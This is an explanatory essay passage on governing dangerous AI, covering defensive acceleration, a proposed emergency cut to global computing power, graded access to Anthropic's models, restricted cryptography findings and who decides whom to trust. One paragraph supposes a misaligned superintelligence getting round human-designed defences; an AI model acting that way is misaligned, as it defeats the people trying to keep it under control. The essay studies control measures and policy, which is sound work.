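In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed making powerful AI less dangerous to live with through "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means developing protective technologies faster than the ones that threaten people. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease, software that can be mathematically proven secure, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. He prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority.

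Cleaner air in buildings could help with either centralised or distributed AI, because a virus designed with AI would infect fewer people whether its maker had downloaded the model or stolen it. OpenAI's principles include a similar commitment to defences that work against any pathogen.

Defence is slow, however, and often unprofitable. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, considers this overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Somebody also has to pay for ventilation that mostly protects other people. Defensive acceleration is therefore a good reason to start building protection now, though that protection may not be ready when the next open model arrives.

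It is also unlikely to be enough against a misaligned superintelligence that could get round defences people had designed. For that emergency, Buterin suggested in January 2025 that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, the largest AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running, and the bodies could approve only all the chips or none.

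If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 90 per cent cut would set the world back about one year and a 99 per cent cut about two. The all-or-nothing rule would stop the three bodies from favouring one country or company. Although the plan comes from someone who strongly distrusts central authority, it would still concentrate power, since any one of the bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to approve it.

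### Graded access

Graded access gives people access to different AI capabilities depending on the risk and how far the supplier trusts them. Anthropic's two most capable public models are an example. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

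Mythos and Fable cost the same, so Mythos users are getting permission rather than a more intelligent model. A novelist or an accountant loses almost nothing by using Fable instead. Anthropic can check users separately for software and biology, which suits the difference between the two fields. This arrangement works only while the company keeps the weights.

Restricting access also works only until open models catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Five months later, an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The restriction still gave defenders a head start, which AISI describes as preparation time.

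OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict access to knowledge as well as models. They found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and told the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

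The details of an attack are harder to keep secret than a model, because they may fit on a few pages and another developer with a similar AI could discover the attack independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Keeping the details secret for a while seems reasonable if engineers use the time to replace the vulnerable systems. Otherwise, the public remains exposed to anyone else who finds the weakness.

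### Who decides who is trusted

All of these plans would leave somebody with power over everyone else's AI:

| Plan | What people would get | What would stay concentrated | Who could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's personal AGI | Use of a capable assistant | Weights, chips and internal research systems | OpenAI or a government |
| Meta's personal superintelligence | Use of an agent, and some weights | The best weights and most of the chips | Meta or a government, except for published weights |
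| Open weights | A model to run, alter and keep | Chips and the newest models | Nobody |
| Dickens's gradual route | Each new model soon after it exists | Frontier development | Whoever ran the assistants |
| Defensive acceleration | Protection from other people's AI | Frontier development and the emergency switch | Depends on the defence |
| Graded access | Safe abilities for all, dangerous ones for some | Weights and the choice of trusted users | The developer or a government |

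Anthropic chooses which organisations to trust with Mythos. But in June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule such choices, when its export controls excluded every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. Under the separate early-access system, the government and the developer jointly choose some of the trusted partners.

When attackers are rare, even careful screening rejects far more honest applicants than attackers. Suppose that 100,000 people apply to use a model and that 100 of them are attackers. If the screening catches 95 per cent of attackers and rejects 5 per cent of honest applicants, it lets in five attackers and turns away 4,995 honest people. Stricter screening would let in fewer attackers but turn away still more honest applicants. Large companies with lawyers and security departments will probably find it easiest to prove that they are trustworthy,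 while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's essential software may struggle.

Those who decide who gets access may have interests of their own. An AI company might favour its best customers or refuse a competitor. The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it may prefer to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. People in other countries rely on the same cryptography but have no vote over the company or the NSA.

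Medicine offers a better model. In many countries, the law determines which drugs need a prescription, a professional body licenses the doctors who write them, and a doctor who loses a licence can appeal. Governments could divide decisions about dangerous AI similarly, with published criteria and an independent body to hear appeals. That body would have to work quickly, because if an appeal took six months, an open-weight model might offer the same abilities to everyone before the applicant got an answer.
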